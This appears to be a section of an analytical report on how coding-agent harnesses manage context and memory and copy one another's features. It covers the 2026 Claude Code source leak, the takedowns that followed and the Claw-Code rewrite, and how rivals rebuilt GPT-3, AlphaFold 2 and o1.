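Suppose a user asks an agent to move an online shop to a new payment library, and the model has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The instructions and the task take up 16,000 tokens, and each step adds about 3,000. After 57 steps the conversation has reached 187,000 tokens. Claude Code starts compaction when about 13,000 tokens remain, so it would now do the following:

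1. Replace any images with short markers.
2. Group the messages and have the model summarise the work so far.
3. Mark the point where the old history ends and the summary begins.
4. Reload up to five files, within a budget of 50,000 tokens, so that the model can carry on editing them.

If the summary takes 3,000 tokens and the files use their full budget, the conversation resumes at 69,000 tokens. The agent can then take another 39 steps before the next compaction.

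Long conversations are also expensive, because the harness resends the history with every call. Over those first 57 calls it sends about 5.7 million tokens, although the conversation is 187,000 tokens long. Model providers discount the opening part of a prompt if it has not changed since an earlier call, a feature called prompt caching. Several harnesses therefore put their fixed instructions first and anything that changes, such as the date, after them.

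A summary can also lose something important. If the user said at step 12 that refunds must keep using the old library, and the summary leaves this out, the agent may later delete the library. To prevent this, Mistral Vibe, the harness of the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary. OpenCode, an open-source harness, has the model update its previous summary under fixed headings such as the objective and the next move, which makes early decisions more likely to survive several rounds of compaction. Hermes closes the old session, keeps it in a searchable database and opens a new session linked to it.

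An agent can also avoid filling its context window by handing work to a sub-agent, a second copy of the loop with its own context. To find every place where the shop uses the old library, a sub-agent might read 100,000 tokens of code and return a 500-token list, and only the list enters the main conversation. Nine of the eleven harnesses support sub-agents, one of them through an extension. Total token use can still be high. Barbaste and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

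None of this helps if the user closes the session and returns the next day, so many harnesses also keep notes in files. Claude Code has a folder of notes for each project, where the rule about refunds could go. Harnesses differ most in who writes these notes and who checks them. In Codex, a background process extracts facts from recent sessions and a sub-agent merges them into the saved notes without human review. Google's Gemini CLI puts proposed additions in an inbox for the user to approve. Hermes limits its notes to two files totaling at most 3,575 characters. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that harnesses have largely converged on how to do compaction but not on how to keep long-term memory.

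### Eleven harnesses at two dates

Barbaste and colleagues read about four million lines of code from eleven harnesses. Four belong to companies that train their own models: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, OpenClaw, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode. The team had examined all but Hermes, Pi and OpenCode in April 2026 and kept those versions, so in July it could compare the code of those eight at both dates.

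| Feature | April, eight harnesses | July, eleven harnesses | Newly counted harnesses that were already in the April sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred tool loading | 1 (Claude Code) | 3 (with Codex and Hermes) | Codex |
| Read-only plan mode, among the four model companies | 2 | 4 | Both |
| File checkpoints during a session, so that users can undo changes | 1 (Mistral Vibe) | 3 (with OpenCode and Hermes) | None |
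| Skill files (packaged instructions for a type of task) | 6 | 9 | None |

Barbaste and colleagues infer from counts like these that a distinctive feature now stays exclusive for only weeks. The evidence does not support so precise a figure. The sample gained three harnesses between the two dates, and these account for part of the apparent spread. Among the eight harnesses examined both times, the number with deferred tool loading rose from one to two, while the number with checkpoints stayed at one and the number with skill files at six. OpenCode may have had checkpoints before April, but the team was not examining it then. The April study also overlooked some features, including a memory system in OpenClaw.

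The changes in Codex are more convincing. Between April and July it gained deferred tool loading, a plan mode and a reviewer model that judges commands which would otherwise need the user's approval, all of which Claude Code already had. This shows that a large competitor can add several such features within one quarter, but how long Codex took to catch up is unknown because the study does not give the dates when each feature first appeared in Claude Code.

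The comparison also cannot show whether Anthropic later borrowed from other developers, because the team had only one copy of the Claude Code source, which had circulated since March 2026, and used it for both dates. It can still show other developers' agents becoming more like Claude Code.

### Copying that leaves a trace

Some shared features probably arose independently. For example, six of the harnesses instruct the model not to do more than the user asked. The wording differs, and any developer who has seen a model change far more code than a bug fix required might add such a rule.

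Shared names and file formats are stronger evidence of borrowing. Codex took nine hook names from Claude Code, including *PreToolUse* and *SubagentStop*, and it offers to convert a user's Claude Code settings into its own. OpenHands reads plugins (packages of add-ons) in Claude Code's format and looks for them in a folder called *.claude-plugin*. OpenCode searches Claude Code's folders for skills, so a skill installed for Claude Code also works in OpenCode.

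This kind of copying mainly makes it easier for customers to switch. Users write the hook names in their own settings, so OpenAI could learn them without Anthropic's source code. The matching names show where the interface came from, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI learned anything that was hard to find out.

In code comments, Hermes's developers credit OpenCode for the method that locates the text to edit, Codex for automated approval of commands, OpenClaw for a prompt that coordinates sub-agents, and another open-source harness, Goose, for the way it supplies hints about a project. A model often reproduces the passage it wants to edit with slightly wrong spacing, so the editing method tries an exact match first and then progressively looser ones. OpenCode's developers in turn credit Gemini CLI and a coding agent called Cline for their version of this method. It therefore passed through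 at least three teams, and each later team could read the previous team's code.

Without such comments, even careful readers can disagree about what happened. OpenHands separates fixed instructions from changing ones in much the same way as Claude Code, and its code is compatible with either independent design or adoption. Barbaste and colleagues say in one part of their study that OpenHands arrived at this design independently, but in another they list it among the features OpenHands adopted from Claude Code.

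Ideas can also spread through advice. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic published four articles on building agents, which recommended simple hand-written loops, a few well-chosen tools and searching for information when it is needed. Much of this advice matches what the other companies built. For instance, none of the eleven harnesses runs its agent on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain. Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether the articles influenced these choices or the companies learned the same lessons on their own.

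An open licence lets a competitor copy the whole harness. Google released Gemini CLI under a permissive licence, and Alibaba built Qwen Code by adapting a copy to its own models. In May 2026 Google announced a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI. Google can keep its later improvements private, but it cannot withdraw the code that Alibaba and others already have.

Comparing source code reveals much less about closed products. Barbaste and colleagues could not read the code of Antigravity CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI or xAI's Grok Build. They had to rely on xAI's documentation to establish that Grok Build supports hooks, skills and other common conventions. Closed products may contain techniques that nobody has copied because no outsider has seen them, which would make the field look more uniform than it is.

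Harness code also reveals little about how models were trained. OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a version of the editing format used in Codex, and gives most other models a tool that replaces one piece of text with another. Its developers presumably found that GPT models handle the Codex format better, perhaps because OpenAI trained them on it. The code doesn't show the tasks, rewards or data that produced this skill.

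### Standards that make the parts interchangeable

Three conventions now let users move tools and instructions between harnesses. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a protocol for connecting models to software. A skill is a folder containing instructions for a particular kind of task, in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts to help. AGENTS.md is a file in a software project with instructions for any agent working on it, such as which tests to run.

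Skills save context in the same way as deferred tool loading. The model initially sees only each skill's name and description, and the harness loads the full instructions if the model chooses that skill. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Roulette* that this makes skills easy to miss. If a job needs four skills and the model independently selects each with a probability of 0.6, it will load all four only about 13% of the time. The format has still spread quickly. Anthropic introduced it, and Codex, OpenCode and Pi now support it as well as Claude Code. Lee and colleagues cite one marketplace that grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days.

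In July, nine of the eleven harnesses supported skills and eight supported MCP. Pi alone accounted for the difference, though Barbaste and colleagues took it as a sign that skills had pulled ahead. Pi's developers had rejected MCP on principle and advised users to write ordinary command-line tools with good instructions instead. By the autumn, however, Lee and colleagues were listing built-in MCP support among Pi's features, so even developers who disliked the standard evidently found it useful to support.

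*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) measured how widely users have adopted such conventions. In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects for AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file for Claude Code. At least one of these files was in 26.3% of the projects, and in 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars (GitHub's version of a "like").

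Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md only to direct Claude Code to AGENTS.md, 182 do the reverse, and 598 maintain two separate sets of instructions. The share of new adopters who started with CLAUDE.md fell from 73.7% between January and August 2025 to 17.1% since May 2026. Project maintainers had largely settled on AGENTS.md as a shared file by the time Claude Code gained support for it on 18 September 2026.

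These projects share little beyond a format. Only 3.4% of the sets of instructions contain a paragraph that also appears word for word in the files of at least two other owners. Researchers disagree about whether the files improve agents' work. The census is therefore good evidence that users can change harnesses easily, but it does not show that the harnesses have become equally good.

### How much a better harness is worth

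How much the spread of harness features matters depends on how much those features improve results. Mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines and a single shell tool, had a reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2026. The reported scores were 69.1% for Codex, which has more than 600,000 lines, 72.7% for Claude Code and 77.6% for OpenHands. The developers measured these scores themselves, with different models and settings, so the scores cannot be used to rank the harnesses. But they show that a very small program can get good results from a strong model.

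Tests that hold the model constant support this conclusion. Liu and Han ran four models on 445 of the benchmark's easier tasks. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi, using four models and 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the larger harnesses raised any model's success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 31 chains in Codex and 39 in mini-SWE-agent, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate was 29.3 percentage points lower in Codex. Seven of the twelve comparisons were too uncertain to show a difference, and the other five favoured mini-SWE-agent.

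Further development does not reliably improve an agent either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks, using the same model throughout. The number of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, while later versions used nearly twice as many tokens. Changes to context management were among those most often associated with worse results. A company that copies a rival's latest feature may therefore make its own product slower or less accurate.

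These tests probably understate the value of memory, because many of the tasks are short. Mini-SWE-agent cannot compact its history, yet it scored about as well as Claude Code, so running out of context must rarely have decided the outcome. Memory management can have a large effect when context is scarce. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score in a 20,000-token window. Bug-fixing scores also don't measure security, interface quality or protection against accidents, which are the purpose of much of the code in large harnesses.

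In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which parts of a harness improve performance. They began with a harness that had only a shell tool and used agents to improve it over ten rounds. In each round, one agent studied the failures, and another edited the harness and predicted which tasks the edits would fix. The system checked the predictions and reversed changes that had not worked. GPT-5.4 powered all the agents. The harness's success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model.

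The team then added each type of change to the original harness separately:

| Version | Success rate | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shell tool only | 69.7% | |
| With the new long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 points |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | +3.3 points |
| With the new middleware (code that intervenes between steps) | 71.9% | +2.2 points |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 points |
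| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 points |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier attempts, and the middleware made the model check its work before finishing. The three positive effects add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained, because several changes prompted the same checks and the agent wasted steps repeating them.

The result suggests that working code and specific lessons are more useful than general advice in a prompt, though the evidence is fairly weak. The gain of 2.2 points amounts to about two of the 89 tasks. The team also developed and tested the changes on the same tasks, so some of the lessons may be specific to that benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the improved harness solved only slightly more tasks than the original (75.6% compared with 75.2%), but it used 12% fewer tokens.

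Without further changes, the same harness did improve the scores of other companies' models. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 51.7% to 61.8%, a Qwen model's by 6.3 points and a Gemini model's by 5.1 points. A developer with a weaker model may therefore gain more from a borrowed harness than the developer that built the harness. But *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that the best harness design varies from one model to the next.

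Keeping a harness secret would thus do little to stop competitors from building good coding agents. They can start from an open harness, copy the public interface of a closed one, or have a model improve a basic one. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds of this kind of improvement in about 32 hours.

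## The Claude Code leak and other unplanned disclosures

Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake on 31 March 2026 and began trying to recall it within a day, but outsiders can still read it. The leak is an unusually well-documented case of a frontier developer disclosing part of its method for building an agent all at once. It helps show whether a company can contain a method after it leaks, and how much rivals gain from it.

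### How the source got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The installed program is compressed, with shortened names and no comments, which makes it hard to read. To help with debugging, developers often produce a source map, a file that links each part of the compressed program to the original code. Some source maps also include a full copy of the original code.

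On 31 March Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a 59.8-megabyte source map. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) reports that the map held the full text of about 1,900 files, or roughly 512,000 lines of code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports instead that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. On either account, anyone who downloaded the update could get the code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, soon noticed the file, and within hours developers had copied the code across GitHub.

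Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. The company called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said the team should have done more to automate a manual step in the release process (ITPro, *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*).

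The mistake was easy to prevent. Xie built a small replica of the faulty package and a scanner that inspects packages before publication. The scanner blocked the replica at all three strictness settings. Xie designed the scanner with this leak in mind, so the test is weak evidence that it would catch other mistakes. Anthropic also had an earlier warning. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic then withdrew that version.

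### What the code contained

The files contained the harness, including its loop, tools and prompts. They also showed how Claude Code assembles the text the model sees at each step, which outsiders had only partly worked out.

Some of the code was for features that Anthropic had not released. Axios describes dozens of feature flags, switches that let a company keep finished code turned off. One unreleased feature would have Claude review its latest session and carry the lessons into later conversations. Another would keep the agent working in the background while the user was idle. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Can't Cover Up Its Claude Code Leak Fast Enough* reports that this background assistant was called Kairos and could reorganise its memories overnight.

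Anthropic said in a statement that the leak did not include the model's weights or any customer data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Security Point Break's *Anthropic Scrambles to Contain Major Leak of ‘Claude Code’ Secrets* (2026). News reports do not mention any training data, reward functions or training code. Anthropic would have had no reason to include these in the package, because Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and calls the model over the internet.

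The code did offer a few hints about other layers of the recipe. For example, Axios mentions internal data on model performance, which might help a rival judge Anthropic's progress. A prompt that warns the model against a particular mistake also suggests that the model tends to make it.

The leaked copy began to go out of date immediately. Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206 by July, and Lee and colleagues used version 2.1.296 for their experiments in October. Barbaste and colleagues warn that the current program differs considerably from the source they studied. They also found that details such as the number of tools in a harness change within weeks, but its basic structure lasts longer. A rival could still learn the general design from the leaked code but would miss later improvements.

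### The takedowns and Claw-Code

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* says the site does little more than check whether a notice meets the law's minimum requirements. A user who disagrees can file a counter-notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court.

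OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* relays a report that Anthropic had forced the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations by the morning of 1 April. The figure usually given is about 8,100 repositories, which are GitHub's project folders. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled one leaked copy and its entire network of forks, which are users' own copies of a repository. Many of the disabled repositories did not contain the leak. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, says that they included legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository.

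Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the others. Security Point Break reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal, as does APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, citing PCMag.

The 8,100 figure counts repositories, although Jenkins's title and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* both describe it as a number of notices or requests. One notice can cover many repositories. Jenkins notes that GitHub received 2,661 DMCA notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice. A company can therefore remove a lot of material quickly, but it can also affect many people who did nothing wrong.

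The takedowns made exact copies harder to find on GitHub but could not delete what people had already downloaded. Barbaste and colleagues were still using a copy of the source in July.

Sigrid Jin, a developer in South Korea, also kept the design available without sharing the original files. Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight and published the result on GitHub as Claw-Code. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted on Slashdot, reported that the programmer behind such a rewrite wanted to preserve the information without risking a takedown. According to Jenkins, xAI gave Jin free use of its Grok model, which Jin said had greatly helped with the project.

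Claw-Code collected 100,000 GitHub stars in a single day, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. Barbaste and colleagues say more cautiously that this happened "within days". Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) shows 191,900 stars on 19 May, but only 89 new ones in a week. By June the project had more than twice as many stars as Codex. Its own introduction says it is not a serious production project, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). The stars are good evidence that news of the rewrite spread fast, but not that people used it for their work.

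### What copyright can and cannot recover

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so it can cover a program's code but not the method the code carries out. For example, any company may build a harness that summarises a conversation when 13,000 tokens of space remain, but it may not copy Anthropic's code for doing this, or a long prompt that asks the model for the summary.

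A rewrite can fall on either side of that line, depending on how people make it:

| What someone does with the leaked code | Likely position under US copyright law |
|---|---|
| Publishes an exact copy | Infringes, if copyright covers the code |
| Translates it closely into another programming language | Probably infringes, because a translation is a derivative work |
| Describes what it does to programmers who have never seen it, and has them write a new program | Generally does not infringe |
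| Gives it to an AI system and publishes the system's rewrite | Uncertain, because no court has ruled on this |

Lawyers call the third approach a clean-room rewrite. Jenkins cites *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case that shows how much work such a rewrite used to take. An Altai employee who had come from Computer Associates copied some of its code into an Altai program. When Altai found out, it had programmers who had not seen the copied code write a new version, which took about six months. The court held Altai liable for the first version but found that the second did not infringe.

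Codex helped Jin produce a first version of Claw-Code overnight, so the work that once discouraged such rewrites has largely disappeared. But Claw-Code may not qualify as a clean-room rewrite. *Vibe Coding* explains that the rewriting team must have no access to the original, and that no court has decided whether an AI system's output can count as independent if someone gave it the original code. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code probably lacks originality, which would make it a derivative work. The project's developers reply that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. An audit that looks only for copied text would not settle the question, since a close translation can infringe without repeating any of the original text.

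Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code is uncertain too. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Jenkins cites reports that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and Cherny has said Claude Code wrote all of his contributions. Anthropic could argue that its engineers directed the work and selected and arranged the results, and a court might protect that human contribution. But if Anthropic sued over Claw-Code, it would risk a ruling that weakened its copyright in Claude Code.

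Trade-secret law protects methods only while they remain secret. *Vibe Coding* calls it the main legal protection still available for AI-written code, provided the company has never exposed the code. The law can help a company sue a former employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality, but it is much less useful against strangers who found the code in a public package.

The takedowns may still have had some value against large competitors. OpenAI develops Codex in public, so Anthropic could search it for copied passages and sue over any it found. A company with a lot of money to lose has good reason to keep the leaked text out of its product. But its engineers could learn the same ideas from news reports or a rewrite of the code, and copyright offers little protection against a competitor that adopts the method without copying the text.

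### Did the leak help rivals?

Much of the early coverage suggested that the leak helped competitors. Axios called it "a free engineering education" for every competitor, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* said that competitors now had a blueprint. An expert quoted in CPO Magazine argued that a competent team could adapt the design to any available model. These claims about what a rival could learn are plausible, but they are not evidence that any rival learned it.

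To show convincingly that a competitor copied from the leak, someone would have to find a feature that was secret until 31 March and that the competitor added afterwards. The two versions would need to share arbitrary details, such as an odd threshold or a sentence in a prompt. The competitor's development records should show no work on the feature before the leak. To show that the feature was worth copying, researchers would also have to test the competitor's agent with and without it, using the same model and tasks.

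The public evidence falls well short of showing this. Codex became more like Claude Code between April and July 2026, but the source comparison that found this covers no period before the leak, so it cannot show whether copying sped up. OpenAI could also have learned of several of the shared features by legitimate means. Plan mode and the hook names are visible to any customer, and Anthropic publicly described deferred tool loading in November 2025.

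Memory is a more suggestive example, because the leaked code included an unreleased feature for learning from past sessions. Barbaste and colleagues list memories among the additions that helped Codex grow from 621,000 to about 1.12 million lines in that quarter. But other harnesses already had some form of memory, and two snapshots of the code can't show whether OpenAI started this work before the leak. Codex's public development history could help answer that.

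Rivals also had many other sources. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own harnesses, so neither needed Anthropic's to build a working one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues mapped the architecture of five harnesses, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, without using Claude Code.

Outsiders could already study Claude Code before the leak. Customers run the program on their own computers, where they can examine the compressed code and record the prompts it sends. Axios cites a TechCrunch report that developers had reverse-engineered it before the leak, which led Anthropic to send a takedown notice. In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, an online forum discussion from the time, one participant had assumed that people were already using Claude Code to turn its own compressed code back into readable code. Another expected the main benefit of having the original source to be the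 comments, since they explain what the programmers were thinking. These are informal opinions, but they suggest that skilled readers mainly gained those explanations from the leak.

A competitor can also measure how well Claude Code works without reading its source. Lee and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model through a service that translates between the two companies' interfaces, and ran Codex with an Anthropic model the same way. With tests like these, a developer can find out whether a rival's harness is better before spending time copying it. Since even mini-SWE-agent fixes bugs about as well as Claude Code, OpenAI and Google probably had little to gain in raw performance. They had more to learn about permissions, costs and convenience, which matter to customers. Claude Code's revenue was more than $2.5 billion a year at the time, according to ITPro, so even modest improvements to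 a competing product could be valuable.

The unreleased features are the hardest part of the leak to assess. Competitors could not have found all of them in documentation, and a list of nearly finished features shows which ideas Anthropic thought were worth paying engineers to build. A rival could reorder its own plans in response without copying any code or leaving evidence that it had done so. If several companies then released background assistants, the cause might be the leak, customer demand, or models becoming reliable enough to run unattended.

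The leak probably saved time for small teams and hobbyists, who could study a mature product's source code with the comments intact. Its most likely benefit to the largest rivals was a somewhat better idea of Anthropic's plans. There is no good evidence that the leak helped anyone train a better model.

Heise online concludes that companies can probably no longer protect intellectual property simply by keeping source code secret. This may be true of programs that customers install, since one packaging error can expose the code and AI can quickly rewrite it. The same reasoning does not apply to weights and training code, which a company can keep on its own servers. Someone could still steal or leak them, but a mistake in a customer release would not normally expose them.

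### What escaped in earlier leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

That leak spread the finished models rather than the method for building them. Meta had already published much of the method in a paper that described the architecture, the main settings, and the sources and proportions of the training data. In April 2023 the company Together and several research groups used that description to build RedPajama, an open dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens. They did not need the leaked weights for this. People who downloaded the weights avoided the cost of training. Meta had trained the largest model on 2,048 advanced chips for about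 three weeks, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller ones on laptops.

The LLaMA leak mattered most to people whom Meta would not have approved for access. Stanford's Alpaca project, which trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions for less than $600, inspired many others. But academics could get the weights by applying to Meta, so Alpaca is not evidence of what the leak made possible. The difference between approved and unapproved users became much smaller in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

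In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", in which a Google employee argued that open-source developers were catching up with both companies at far lower cost. Much of the argument rested on LoRA, a technique that adapts a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Microsoft researchers had published LoRA in 2021, so the memo revealed an insider's judgement about which public methods mattered, rather than a secret algorithm. That kind of knowledge usually reaches competitors when someone changes jobs. The memo may have encouraged open developers, but it was one employee's opinion and does not establish how large Google's technical lead was.

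Some leaks reveal that a result is possible but not how to achieve it. Days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 files open to the public. Nolan reports that they included a draft announcement of a model, called Mythos or Capybara, that the draft described as larger and more capable than Anthropic's existing Opus models. Rivals could learn from the draft that building a larger model had produced a more capable one. They would have learned this anyway when Anthropic announced the model, so the leak gave them a head start at most.

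Published accounts of these leaks do not mention any secret training data, graders or records of failed training runs. A rival that wanted them would still have had to reconstruct them or hire people who knew about them.

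## Rebuilding a rival's method from partial information and from hired staff

A developer without a leaked copy of a rival's method can try to reconstruct it from what the rival has made public, or hire people who already know it. Three well-documented reconstructions give some idea of how much a developer must disclose before others can reproduce its method.

| Original | What was public at first | Who followed | Time taken | How close they came |
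|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI (May 2020) | A detailed paper, but no weights or training code | DeepMind, with Gopher | 7 months | Better |
| GPT-3 | The same, plus two years of related papers and tools | Meta, with OPT-175B | 23 months | About equal |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind (November 2020) | An outline of the design | Academics, with RoseTTAFold | About 7 months | 80.3% against 90.2% on one accuracy measure |
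| o1, OpenAI (September 2024) | The general idea, some results and a few examples | DeepSeek, with R1, and Moonshot, with Kimi k1.5 | About 4 months | About equal in mathematics |

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion weights, far larger than its predecessors, and it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread over the next two years in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but it was developing its own design rather than copying GPT-3. Meta did set out to match GPT-3 and took 23 months to publish an equally good model, though it worked on the project for only about 11 weeks of that time.

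Meta also spent much less than OpenAI. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent $6 million. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's figure is $15 million to $130 million. Meta had chips up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's and could use software and research that had not existed in 2020. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

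Most developers couldn't follow sooner because they lacked the compute and, to a lesser extent, the expertise. Data and algorithms held them back much less. DeepMind and Google already had the means to build such a model but, according to Cottier, didn't know that it would be so useful or that larger models would improve so predictably.

RoseTTAFold is an example of what a strong team can build from an outline of a rival's method. The rival system, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In November 2020 it won CASP14, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A team led by David Baker's group at the University of Washington then built RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reports that the team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, including that a single network turned lists of related proteins into a finished structure,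 but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques.

Baker's group published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. Epoch AI, reading from a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones. Baker's group had come second at CASP14, so few other teams could have done as much with the same outline. OpenFold, an academic project, did not match AlphaFold 2 until 2022, after DeepMind had published its paper, the weights and the code for running the model, though not the code for training it.

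OpenAI disclosed even less about o1 when it released a preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. It reported that results improved with more training and more time to reason, and it published a few examples of the model's reasoning. It did not describe the algorithm or the training data, and it hid the full reasoning from users.

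DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and k1.5 scored 77.5%, while OpenAI's December version of o1 scored 79.2%. R1 scored lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though Epoch's figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

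The two Chinese companies had arrived at similar and fairly simple forms of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used GRPO, which it had published seven months before o1 appeared, so some of its work predated OpenAI's announcement. The four-month figure also excludes any time OpenAI had o1 before announcing it, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier.

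These cases are all famous successes, and teams that fail to reproduce a result rarely publish their failures. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, is an exception because it worked in the open. It set out to match GPT-3 but had produced only a 20-billion-weight model by 2022, which Cottier counts as an unsuccessful attempt. If nine other companies had tried to reproduce o1 in the autumn of 2024 and given up, the public record would look much the same. Four months is therefore the time the fastest teams needed, and a typical team might take far longer or never succeed.

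Studies that choose papers before trying to reproduce them avoid this problem, because they count the failures. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In one, researchers reproduced 5 of 15 AI papers that shared only data (33%) and 6 of 7 that shared both data and code (86%). The samples are so small that the 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 15–58% and 49–97%). Researchers who release their code may also have sounder results to begin with. In another study, a researcher wrote the algorithms from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers, so a written description is often enough for ordinary research. Few of those papers involved anything like training a frontier model.

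### Why it helps to know that something works

An announcement that a method works can save a rival a lot of effort, even if it contains no technical details. One reason is that new methods usually fail at first, and a laboratory cannot easily tell whether the idea is wrong or its own code has a bug.

Suppose that a good idea still fails in four attempts out of five because of bugs or poor settings, and that a bad idea always fails. A laboratory that initially gives the idea a 20% chance of being good will become more doubtful with each failure. After four, it should put the chance at

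0.2 × 0.8⁴ / (0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

A laboratory that doesn't know whether a method works may reasonably give up after four failed attempts. One that has watched a rival succeed might start out 95% confident that the method works, and the same four failures would only lower that to 89%, so it will keep looking for the bug. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools.

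Rivals who learn from an announcement that a solution exists still have many possible methods to test. After o1 appeared, outside researchers suspected that OpenAI had used tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning, or a separate model that graded every step. Moonshot reported that k1.5 needed neither. DeepSeek tried both while developing R1 and could not get either to work well at scale. Reporting this in the R1 paper probably saved other teams from repeating the experiments.

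Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with scale, another developer would have needed about six months to make either discovery, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Withholding the papers would therefore have delayed rivals, but probably not for years.

### Tacit knowledge, from bombs to training runs

Even a team that knows that a method works may lack the tacit knowledge to use it. For example, an engineer may recognize from the shape of a curve that a training run is about to collapse, but be unable to state a rule for recognizing it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about such knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which drew on interviews with American bomb designers.

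MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that building a nuclear weapon takes judgement as well as physics, blueprints and materials. Designers acquire that judgement by working alongside experienced colleagues and seeing how real tests turn out. Because computer simulations only approximate a bomb, designers relied on experience to decide how far to trust them. If every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in the limited sense that a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft, even with the documents in front of them.

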